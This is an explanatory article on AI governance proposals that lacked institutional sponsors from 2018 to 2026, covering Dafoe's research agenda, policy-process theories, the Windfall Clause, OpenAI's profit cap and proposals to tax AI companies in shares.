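# AI governance proposals that found no institutional home, 2018 to 2026

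## What counts as an institutional home, and how does a proposal get one?

AI governance is the body of norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), together with the research and policy work that aims to make the technology turn out well. This wording closely follows the definition that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped to found the field, gives in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022). He also argues there that the field's scope should match the size of the problem. A neighbouring field, AI safety, deals with the technical problem of building systems that do what their makers intend.

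Since about 2018, AI governance researchers have written many proposals. Some would have developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Others would commit companies to giving away part of any enormous profits, make developers pay for harm even if they were careful, stop a small group from using AI to seize control of a state, or create new international bodies. Testing gained staff, budgets and laws. For years nobody had the job of advancing the other ideas, although several found sponsors in 2025 and 2026.

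Some of the people who write and promote such proposals work in university centres or in groups that grew out of them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and is now independent. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and 74 people took its three-month fellowship that year. Others work at think tanks such as the Brookings Institution, which write mainly for officials. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made an early grant of $276,000, *Governance of AI Programme*, for work under Dafoe, then at Yale. AI companies employ people to write the companies' safety policies, and governments run technical institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models.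 People move between these places, and in 2025 former GovAI fellows and visitors went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British institute.

Proposals come from all of these sources. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals from sponsors including industry, academia and state government. It found that most relied on skilled people and sound processes inside companies, but that they differed on which techniques reduce risk. CSET also asked who would have to carry out each proposal and whether those people could do it. For many of the proposals that stalled, there is no good answer to who could do the work.

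### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), an early research agenda written at Oxford that maps the field, asks the reader to imagine that a leading laboratory foresees a breakthrough. With a big push, the laboratory could gain superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself within 6 to 24 months. The agenda defines the governance problem as preparing for that moment. It lists four ways the moment could end in catastrophe: totalitarianism that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow loss of values as everyone adapts to competition.

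The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe explains by comparing them to building a new city. Research on the *technical landscape* covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and whether it can be safe, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. Research on *AI politics* covers firms, governments and publics, who resemble the developers, residents and businesses with conflicting plans for the same land. Work on *ideal governance* is like the master plan, which describes what people would choose to build if they could cooperate well enough.

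Most of the proposals that later struggled already appear in the agenda as questions. Dafoe sketches four models for an international body, from a standards agency up to an authority that would itself control the dangerous technology. Under ideal governance, Dafoe discusses how to keep a would-be tyrant from hijacking institutions and how to share wealth. Dafoe argues that a promise to share extreme wealth should be easiest to obtain now, before anybody has it, because people discount distant gains, an extra dollar means little to someone who is already immensely rich, and nobody yet knows who the winners of the AI economy will be.

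In 2018, Dafoe described research on ideal governance as the "least developed" of the three parts, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. GovAI's list of workstreams for 2025 suggests that the topic has gained few sponsors since. The six workstreams are risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation, and the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). None is about ideal governance. One organisation's list cannot represent a whole field, but GovAI grew up around the agenda, so ignorance of the idea is unlikely to explain the gap.

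The agenda also suggests that people are likely to neglect two kinds of question: those that do not directly serve some actor's profit or power, including many long-term and global questions, and those outside what traditional research communities study. If this guess is right, it will be hard to find a particular person or institution to take up the parts of the agenda that matter to everyone.

By 2019 Dafoe had added a fourth part, "policy", which translates long-term goals into concrete near-term actions (slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, 2019). Proposals that never find an institutional home tend to get stuck at this step.

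### Homes, hosts and the stages of uptake

An institutional home is an organisation with the staff, money and mandate to develop a proposal and press for its adoption. A research grant is not enough, because the work usually ends when the paper is published. A research centre may keep staff on a topic for years and still lack the mandate, since US law limits how much lobbying a charity funded by tax-deductible donations can do.

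A home, as the term is used here, is whoever campaigns for a proposal, while a host is the agency that would run the policy after its adoption. A proposal for a new licensing office needs both a campaigner and a government department willing to house the office. A proposal with a good home can still fail because it has no host.

A five-stage scale shows how far a proposal has progressed. Model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, have passed through all five stages.

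1. *Someone funds research.* Charitable donors paid for early tests of whether language models could do such things as copy themselves or acquire money without help. The Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit, ran tests of this kind on models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022 and early 2023.
2. *An organisation keeps staff on it.* The Center's testing team became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. GovAI now has a Threat Modelling Team, whose members work out what test results imply about risk in the real world.
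3. *Someone drafts usable text.* GovAI researchers wrote STREAM, a standard for how companies should report their evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities.
4. *A government, company or international body adopts it.* Several leading AI companies test their systems for biological knowledge that a terrorist could misuse. The British government founded its testing institute in 2023.
5. *It binds someone.* Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has obliged developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to document their own attempts to make the models misbehave.

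The order is loose. STREAM dates from 2025, two years after the British institute opened, and drafting and adoption have continued at the same time. A proposal can also move back down the scale when a sponsor loses interest or a new government repeals a rule, so its position is accurate only as of a given date.

A GovAI report from December 2025 shows the kind of work that staff at the second stage produce. In it, Luca Righetti examined what the evaluations imply about bioterrorism. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would then rise from about 0.15% to 1.0%, or some 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar middle estimates, all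 with wide uncertainty. An official can put even a shaky estimate like this in a briefing, and few of the neglected proposals have anything comparable.

### Eleven orphaned policies

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a catalogue of eleven "orphaned" AI policies. An orphaned policy is a published idea that nobody is drafting into usable text or showing to the people who could enact it. The author blamed a shortage of advocates, estimating that there was at most one for every three researchers.

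| Proposal | What it would do | What the author found missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall profits clause | Commit a company in advance to share extreme profits from AI | Sample wording for a corporate charter or bylaws |
| Antitrust waiver | Let rival developers meet to agree safety standards without fear of prosecution | A draft letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| Strict liability | Make developers pay for harm even where they took reasonable care | Bills ready for use in all fifty states, and test cases in court |
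| Visa reform | Bring more AI researchers to the United States and so ease the race with China | A bill or regulation, and a choice of visa category |
| Insurance requirements | Oblige developers to carry a minimum amount of cover | The minimum itself, the deductible and the exclusions |
| Public grant funding | Reserve part of federal AI research money for safety | Any follow-up to a $20 million allocation in 2023 |
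| Global crisis hotline | Connect governments during an AI emergency | Staffing, authority and a treaty or other founding document |
| Compute monitoring | Track large clusters of AI chips | Inspectors, penalties, and estimates of cost and time |
| Boycott or ban of autonomous weapons | Restrict weapons that select and attack targets without human control | Treaty text, and a specific policy for the US military |
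| Industry standards | Get companies to follow the government's voluntary framework for AI risk | Public promises, and scorecards to check them |
| Structured access | Give outside researchers controlled access to company models | Minimum terms that companies could sign |

The author compiled the list informally from policies known from the Center's own work, warned that good candidates might be missing, and asked readers for corrections. As an advocate, the author also had a stake in concluding that the field needs more advocacy. The label covers very different situations. At the time of writing, a bill in Congress already proposed location checks on exported chips, which are one part of compute monitoring, and several state legislatures had considered changes to liability law. The government's risk framework was finished and public but lacked a campaign to make companies follow it. These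 three were much further along the five-stage scale than the crisis hotline, for which nobody had worked out even the basic design. The catalogue is best read as one well-placed person's list, at one date, of ideas that person liked. One reader replied that a healthy pipeline ought to discard most of its ideas.

Drafting legislation teaches things that research does not. When the Center wrote model legislation for a federal office to oversee advanced AI, congressional staff kept asking which cabinet department would run it. To answer, the Center's staff studied how the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments are organised. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency within Commerce that wrote the risk framework. The Center ruled it out after talking with NIST employees, because the agency does not regulate and its people had no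 interest in hosting enforcement. The Center concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024.

The author doubted that a literature review would have revealed this, because academic papers seldom mention what NIST's staff would be willing to do. So a proposal may look complete but lack a host, and no one will notice until somebody tries to write the bill. The episode suggests that proposals should be very specific. A proposal could say, for example, that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect annual reports on named models of chip, rather than that the government could make chip owners register. The author cited a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an AI early-warning system as a good example short of legislation, since it included a budget, a staffing estimate and an administrative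 home.

### Kingdon's streams and windows

Drafting matters so much because of how governments pay attention. The standard account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book about the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it. Kingdon argued that noticing a problem, working up options and choosing one are separate "streams" of activity that can happen in any order.

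In the problem stream, attention lurches from one issue to another. A disaster or scandal may set it off, but even a major event fades quickly unless it confirms a worry that people already had. The policy stream is slower. Specialists in universities, agencies, congressional offices and interest groups pass ideas around, combine them and tone them down until the wider community can live with them. Kingdon called this process "softening", and identified what helps an idea to survive it:

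- it would work technically;
- it fits the values of the specialists;
- its cost is tolerable;
- the public would accept it;
- elected politicians have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

The politics stream holds elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which the streams meet, meaning that people are worried about a problem, a workable solution exists, and those in power have a reason to choose it. Most windows close unused, so successful advocates, whom scholars call policy entrepreneurs, prepare early. In Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

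On this account, attention moves on before anyone can draft a solution from scratch, so an orphaned policy still at the research stage when its window opens will probably miss it. Kingdon also observed that policymakers may not give a problem sustained attention until they know a solution exists. The lack of a draft may therefore be one reason nobody in government seems to care.

Later scholars have revised the theory, and Signé (2026) reviews their work for Brookings in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. One revision separates an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal come together, from a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the result. Vetoes, party discipline and vote counts matter in the decision window, so a bill that passes a legislature but dies on a governor's desk has got through only the first window. Another group of researchers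 argues that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to raise some issues above others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Signé also reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff of whether attention to AI on social media influences Congress. Schiff found that it does when the public discusses the economics of AI, but found no such effect when the public discusses ethics, even though Congress was itself talking more about ethics.

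The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that anyone can look back at an adopted policy and find a window that explains it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, leading exponents of the theory, present it as applying when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, which describes most politics. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, but say that few stay close to the original concepts. Signé treats the difficulty of testing the framework as one of its main limitations and describes attempts to fix this with measurable signs, such as a sudden change in an indicator, a proposal's budgetary cost, and how much organised opposition it faces. For AI policy, the minimum precaution is to identify the window from events such as elections or accidents, without looking at which proposals succeeded.

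### Carpenter and the gatekeepers

Kingdon's advocates are already inside or near government. Many of the neglected AI proposals failed at an earlier stage, because no established organisation took them up. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who researches international campaigns, has studied this stage.

Since the early 1990s campaigners have won bans on some weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons have drawn no campaign at all. Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) argues that the difference depends heavily on the best-connected organisations in the network of campaigners, more than on states or on the individuals who first raise an issue. When these gatekeepers decline a cause, smaller groups tend not to hear of it or not to believe in it. Carpenter summarises the argument in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle* (2011),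 a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, as "it matters which organizations take up the issue".

Warnings about fully autonomous weapons led to an international campaign only after a prominent organisation took them up. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a few specialists who called themselves the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been giving these warnings since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored them. Human Rights Watch, one of the world's best-known human rights organisations, took up the issue in 2012, and by April 2013 the campaign had launched outside Parliament in London.

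A proposal can have an institutional home and still not be adopted. Governments began talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, but the talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

Carpenter and several colleagues asked practitioners in focus groups how gatekeepers choose issues, and reported the answers in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). The participants mentioned five sets of factors: the people promoting the issue, the organisations that might adopt it, the political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they judged particular candidate issues, though, they relied far more consistently on the last two. These are the practitioners' own accounts, which may be incomplete.

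Smyhora's (2015) review of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* lists the main features that make an issue attractive to gatekeepers: an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal. A new issue should also differ from what the gatekeeper already does without clashing with it. Opponents of infant male circumcision failed on several of these counts. The perpetrators were parents, medical proof of harm was lacking, and the World Health Organization was promoting the procedure against HIV. Neglected AI proposals often lack obvious victims and perpetrators too. Proposals to share future AI profits, for example, have no victims yet because the profits do not exist.

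Smyhora objects that Carpenter's book leaves out the special interests that may sway gatekeepers. Other scholars have since doubted that a few central organisations can promote or block causes at will, pointing to the long-standing professional ties among campaigners, who compete for control of issues. Carpenter studied human rights and humanitarian groups, but the AI governance network is younger and smaller, and a funder there may do the screening that Human Rights Watch did for weapons.

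### Four explanations

Four explanations for the pattern in AI governance come from this material or from what people in the field say about it, and each predicts something different.

The first explanation is securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that it receives the attention, money and powers reserved for such threats. If securitization determines which proposals find a home, those with a plausible national security case should advance further than similar ones without it, and a stalled proposal should start to progress when its advocates recast it as defence. The crisis hotline fits this view poorly, because its security case is as strong as any, yet in 2025 it was still only an idea.

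A measurable proposal, one that comes with a test, a threshold or a count, gives officials something to write into a rule and companies something to comply with, which helps it meet Kingdon's criterion of technical feasibility. If measurability helps proposals find a home, structural proposals, which would change who holds power, wealth or responsibility rather than the properties of a particular model, should lag behind. They should catch up if someone finds a number to attach to them. Few easily measured proposals should be left without a home, but compute monitoring, which involves counting chips, has not found one.

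If political timing matters more than a proposal's content, proposals with little in common should succeed or fail together as governments change or accidents happen, and the same text should fail in one year and pass in another. When political conditions become favorable, proposals with finished drafts should do better than those without.

The last explanation is funders' interests. If it is right, proposals should advance when a donor or company with money wants them and stall when they would hurt that donor or company. A new funder should change a proposal's fortunes even if politics and the proposal itself stay the same. "Interests" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. A donor may pass over an idea because it threatens the donor's wealth or because the donor is interested in something else, and only the first is a conflict of interest.

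Model evaluations fit all four explanations. They were tied to the threat of bioterrorism and produced a score, and they were ready when public concern about AI rose in 2023. Donors backed them, and they left the companies' ownership and profits alone. The field's clearest success therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

A list of failed proposals cannot by itself show what kept them from finding a home, because it leaves out the proposals that were adopted. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of the eleven orphans lacked a security case. If eight in eleven adopted proposals also lacked one, a security case made no difference. If only one in eleven did, then learning that a proposal lacks a security case multiplies the odds that it is an orphan by eight. Political scientists call the mistake of looking only at the failures selecting on the dependent variable. Carpenter's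 work on weapons avoided it by comparing banned weapons with similar ones that nobody had campaigned against.

Proposals that changed status provide better evidence, because the idea stays much the same while its circumstances change. The explanations are still hard to separate, since a change of government can bring new money, new ways of describing threats and a new policy window in the same month.

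## What did the Windfall Clause ask of AI companies, and why did none sign it?

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed a "common good principle". It holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom offered the clause as one way for a company to honour the principle. Shareholders would keep all profits up to some enormous ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity in equal shares. Bostrom reasoned that signing should cost almost nothing because any given firm is very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

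Six researchers at GovAI turned this sketch into a proposal that a company's lawyers could examine. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) considers a future in which AI does most paid work and a few firms collect the proceeds. The researchers thought this unlikely but possible, and they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause. They wanted people to debate it while the stakes were still low.

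### The brackets

The clause would be a contract between the company and a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money. The company's annual payment would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A fixed dollar threshold would become outdated, since a profit that looks enormous today might look ordinary in an economy several times larger.

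The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company never ends up with less by earning more. Under Bostrom's version, shareholders would have gained nothing from profit above the ceiling.

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion in 2026. The table uses that figure to convert the proposed brackets into dollars and calculate what a hypothetical company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe.

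| Profit as a share of gross world product | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1 to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | $147.4 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | $0 |

A company with about $2 trillion in profit would owe about $159 billion, or 7.9% of that profit. A company whose profit equaled 1% of world output would owe less than 1% of its profit, and one whose profit equaled 10% would owe about 18%.

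The 1% rate roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its purpose is mostly practical, because small early payments would let the distributor learn its job while little money was at stake and would later help show a court that the company had meant to be bound.

When the proposal came out, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm profitable enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since crossed the first threshold. Its pre-tax income for 2024 was about $120 billion and that year's threshold was $112 billion, so it would have owed roughly $80 million under the clause. No company is close to the 20% bracket, which begins at profits of 1% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found none in history that would have reached it.

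"The Windfall Clause" offered these rates only as an illustration. It also listed designs that later became relevant, such as having companies owe shares instead of cash, or basing the obligation on market value instead of profit.

### Why a company might agree, and whether its directors may

Signing was voluntary, so the proposal had to appeal to companies' interests. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to gain goodwill from customers and an advantage in hiring, since many AI researchers prefer to work for firms they consider responsible. They cited one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. They also expected governments to be slower to nationalise or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its windfall.

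The last motive has a precedent. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

These benefits would begin on the day of signing, while any costs might be decades away. To show how small the costs looked, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, the payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019. Given the 1% chance, the expected cost was about $650 million, some 60%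 more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year.

The legal case for signing also depends on the low expected cost. Directors owe duties to shareholders, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach. The proposal focuses on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Courts there defer to directors' business decisions and have upheld charitable gifts on the theory that goodwill helps the company. The gifts must be "reasonable", and judges have looked for guidance to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts worth up to 10% of its taxable income. One court approved a settlement that included funding for a museum, although objectors put the gift at 15 to 17% of the company's net income.

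Under the illustrative brackets, a signatory would not owe more than 10% of its profit until it made about $2.4 trillion a year. For profits beyond that, O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, as with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and they eventually yielded more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were lawful because nobody could have counted on such a gain. Shareholders would normally have about three years from the signing to sue, so a challenge after the profits arrived would come too late.

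But the expected cost of signing rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, more than 250 times the original estimate. Directors who signed at that point would be giving away something of obvious value, and the comparison with the 2005 options would no longer protect them so well. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, as Dafoe had in the 2018 agenda. By 2026 investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). That price makes sense only if its profits grow enormously, so the period when signing was cheap may well be over.

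### Rivals, loopholes and courts

Investors might prefer a competitor that had not signed, which would penalise the more public-spirited company in a race. O’Keefe and colleagues suggested that a signatory could pay in shares, and could later sell new shares with a prior claim on any windfall, so that new investors would not bear the cost. But a start-up could keep selling these exempt shares until they made up nearly the whole company, and without the exemption new investors would bear the cost. The proposal does not resolve this problem, and O’Keefe and colleagues accepted that a clause with unavoidable bad incentives might not be worth pursuing.

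The proposal has better answers about hidden profits. A company could not avoid the clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary if the contract bound the parent and counted the whole group's earnings. It could not lawfully pay everything out as dividends first, because Delaware companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities. Selling the technology to a company that had not signed should not help either, since the sale price would count as profit.

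*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a study of English law by John Bridge, then a law student, found a gap in the last answer. A developer could sell or license its technology for a lump sum before anyone could prove that a windfall was coming. The sum might well fall below the threshold, and if the buyer had acted in good faith, an English court would not undo the deal.

Bridge also doubted that a developer would keep the promise even without such a sale. If the developer broke the contract, the distributor would have to prove its losses in court, and a judge might dismiss the idea that one company was about to earn more than 1% of world output as "remote speculation". The developer would certainly pay if it kept its word. If it broke its word, it would face only some chance of paying the same amount or less, plus legal fees. Breaking the promise is cheaper for most values of that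 chance.

Bridge proposed several fixes. A panel of experts, chosen in advance, could set the damages instead of a sceptical judge. The company could promise a unique class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something the other side cannot buy elsewhere. The contract could also state that a windfall was not speculative, though Bridge thought a court would probably refuse to enforce that term. American law may be more favourable, since its courts have traditionally favoured charitable pledges and often enforce them even when the donor gets nothing in return.

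Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, had raised a more basic worry in 2020, in a critique later published online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The people drafting the clause in 2020 might have had $10 million, so their text would have to withstand an opponent with a million times their budget. Leike found few precedents close to this. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, McDonald's sued two campaigners who had to represent themselves, and outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

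Leike's figures fit Bostrom's version, in which everything above $1 trillion goes to humanity. Under the 2020 brackets, at today's world output, the same company would owe about $2 trillion, so the ratio would be nearer two hundred thousand to one. That is still far outside anything courts have dealt with. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since after a certain point the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence. This is probably right about a trial, but a company that rich could also try to influence lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues listed bribery and threats among the ways a signatory might escape, and conceded that the clause alone could not preserve the rule of law. They suggested modest precautions. The contract could name a country with strong courts, require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees, and give the distributor a stake in the company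 and access to its AI for litigation.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to go to a distributor that would spend it effectively, resist capture, have a claim to speak for the people it served, and still be acceptable to the companies. They sketched three: a fund in which experts choose the projects that most improve human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a set of teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. The safeguards include a limit on what any one country could receive and a rule that managers may not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. They preferred a global recipient to a national tax because the tax would mostly help the country that collected it, though they would have let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. None of the sketches gives the public any say over the AI itself, which the company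 would still control.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI had already adopted something similar. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. First-round investors could earn at most one hundred times what they put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

O'Keefe and colleagues treated OpenAI's cap on investor returns as a variant of their idea. Under both, private owners stop collecting all the profits past a certain threshold. But OpenAI's cap limited what each investor could receive, regardless of the company's size relative to the world economy, and the excess would go to OpenAI's own nonprofit, which had no duty to distribute it as widely as the Windfall Clause required.

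The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above the caps in exchange for a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. It kept the power to appoint the company's board.

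Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company paid its owners $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing above the caps under the old structure, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure, while the stake would bring it $2.6 trillion before any extra shares. The nonprofit gained in the more likely outcomes and lost in the extreme one, which the Windfall Clause was meant to cover.

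OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed that March to invest up to $40 billion, but the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is the best available evidence for the objection about rivals, since OpenAI dropped the cap when it needed investors' money.

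### Where the proposal stood in December 2026

AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by 2025 (*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*). The answer was no, and the final forecast had put the chance at 1%. No company is known to have signed one since.

It is unclear whether anyone ever asked an AI company to sign the Windfall Clause. The 2025 catalogue of orphaned policies reports no known sample clause and no known attempt to persuade a particular company. Bridge planned to study the clause in seven legal systems but shelved the project in 2023, leaving advice on what a contract should contain but no complete text. On the five-stage scale, the proposal passed the first stage easily, with money from Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council and OpenAI itself, among others. GovAI researchers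 worked on it for a time, but it had no lasting staff. At the third stage, it has a scale of rates and some drafting notes.

Lack of access does not explain why no company signed, since Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, already had an OpenAI address when the proposal appeared. Companies could also look generous without pledging a percentage of their profits. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies all claim to be working for humanity's benefit, a claim that does not commit them to any payment. Signing might also have drawn unwelcome attention by suggesting that the company expected to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a signature is evidence of the opposite, because directors who foresaw enormous profits would be less willing to sign them away. The logic is sound, but few politicians would reason that way.

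*The Windfall Clause* was right that companies would want the goodwill. In October 2026, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) puts the stake at $48 billion. *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (Liu, 2026) reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has not disclosed. If each step is measured from that baseline, the total could reach 13% once the company was worth three times the baseline. An adviser on stock market listings told Liu that the timing was "beneficial from an image perspective".

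This is the closest any large AI company has come to offering a windfall clause, and it combines two of the 2020 variants, payment in shares and a link to market value. It would also deliver money much sooner. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it would owe nothing under the 2020 brackets. But the increases are at the board's discretion, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside distributor that could enforce its contract in court, which Anthropic's fund lacks.

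## How did sharing AI wealth become a matter for governments?

The Windfall Clause relied on companies to volunteer. Governments can tax companies instead, but for years, while the gains from AI were hypothetical, hardly any officials worked on how to share them. Tax scholars mostly debated "robot taxes", which would make employers pay when machines replaced their workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes that debate as largely theoretical. An ordinary tax on profits would have raised nothing from OpenAI in 2024, when it expected to lose about $5 billion.

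By 2026 there was AI wealth to tax, because investors were already paying for profits the companies had not yet made. Politicians could now name the companies, their owners and the sum at stake. OpenAI turned down an offer of nearly $100 billion in February 2025, and by the summer of 2026 both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion.

Voters were also growing uneasy about AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, was attacking AI companies on his *War Room* programme over copyright, jobs and the power of a few technologists, and polls showed similar worries among Trump's supporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Measured economic damage seems to have mattered less. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing the gains from AI, observed in its newsletter *How Trump and Sanders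 would take AI stocks* that opinion on redistribution was shifting fast while AI's measured economic effects were still limited.

### A tax in shares

The plan that reached the Senate came from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their *Sharing the Algorithm* (*Columbia Journal of Tax Law*, 2025) proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax by issuing new shares to the public. For example, a company with 95 shares could issue five more, and the public would own 5% of the company. The company would spend no cash, but existing shareholders would bear the cost because each would own a smaller percentage.

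A tax paid in shares can reach a company that is losing money, and it can reach foreign investors, whom the United States cannot easily tax directly. If a Saudi state fund owned part of an American AI company, issuing new shares to pay the tax would dilute the fund's stake along with everyone else's. Shares also carry votes, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the public to have a say in boardrooms so it could press companies to deal with problems such as discriminatory algorithms before regulators had to act.

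Their moral argument rests largely on training data. AI companies built their models from writing, images and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over roughly 500,000 pirated books. But most people whose words went into the models are not published authors, and few could ever prove a claim. A tax would compensate the public as a whole. In a small precedent, a judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave people suing Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, a 23% stake in it.

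Bearer-Friend and Polcz left the tax rate open but did "not envision a controlling interest". They wanted to levy the tax only once, because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. They preferred to put the shares in a public fund, since millions of individual shareholders would have little influence. The fund would keep the shares and could borrow against them when it needed cash.

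The biggest legal risk is that a court might decide the government was taking property, for which it must pay, rather than collecting a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The shells were ordinary traded goods, as shares on a stock exchange arguably are. No court has tested this argument, and it looks weaker for a company whose shares do not yet trade publicly.

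None of this seems to come from the Windfall Clause, which the article does not mention. Bearer-Friend had already written about non-cash taxes, and in 2023 about using a levy on listed companies' shares to pay for reparations. The article also builds on a 2022 proposal by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman to tax corporations' stock. OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed a related idea in 2021, an American Equity Fund to which large companies would contribute shares every year. O'Keefe and colleagues had listed payment in shares as a variant of their clause, so several people probably had the idea separately. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Faivre and Cen survey, discuss wealth funds and windfall clauses side by side.

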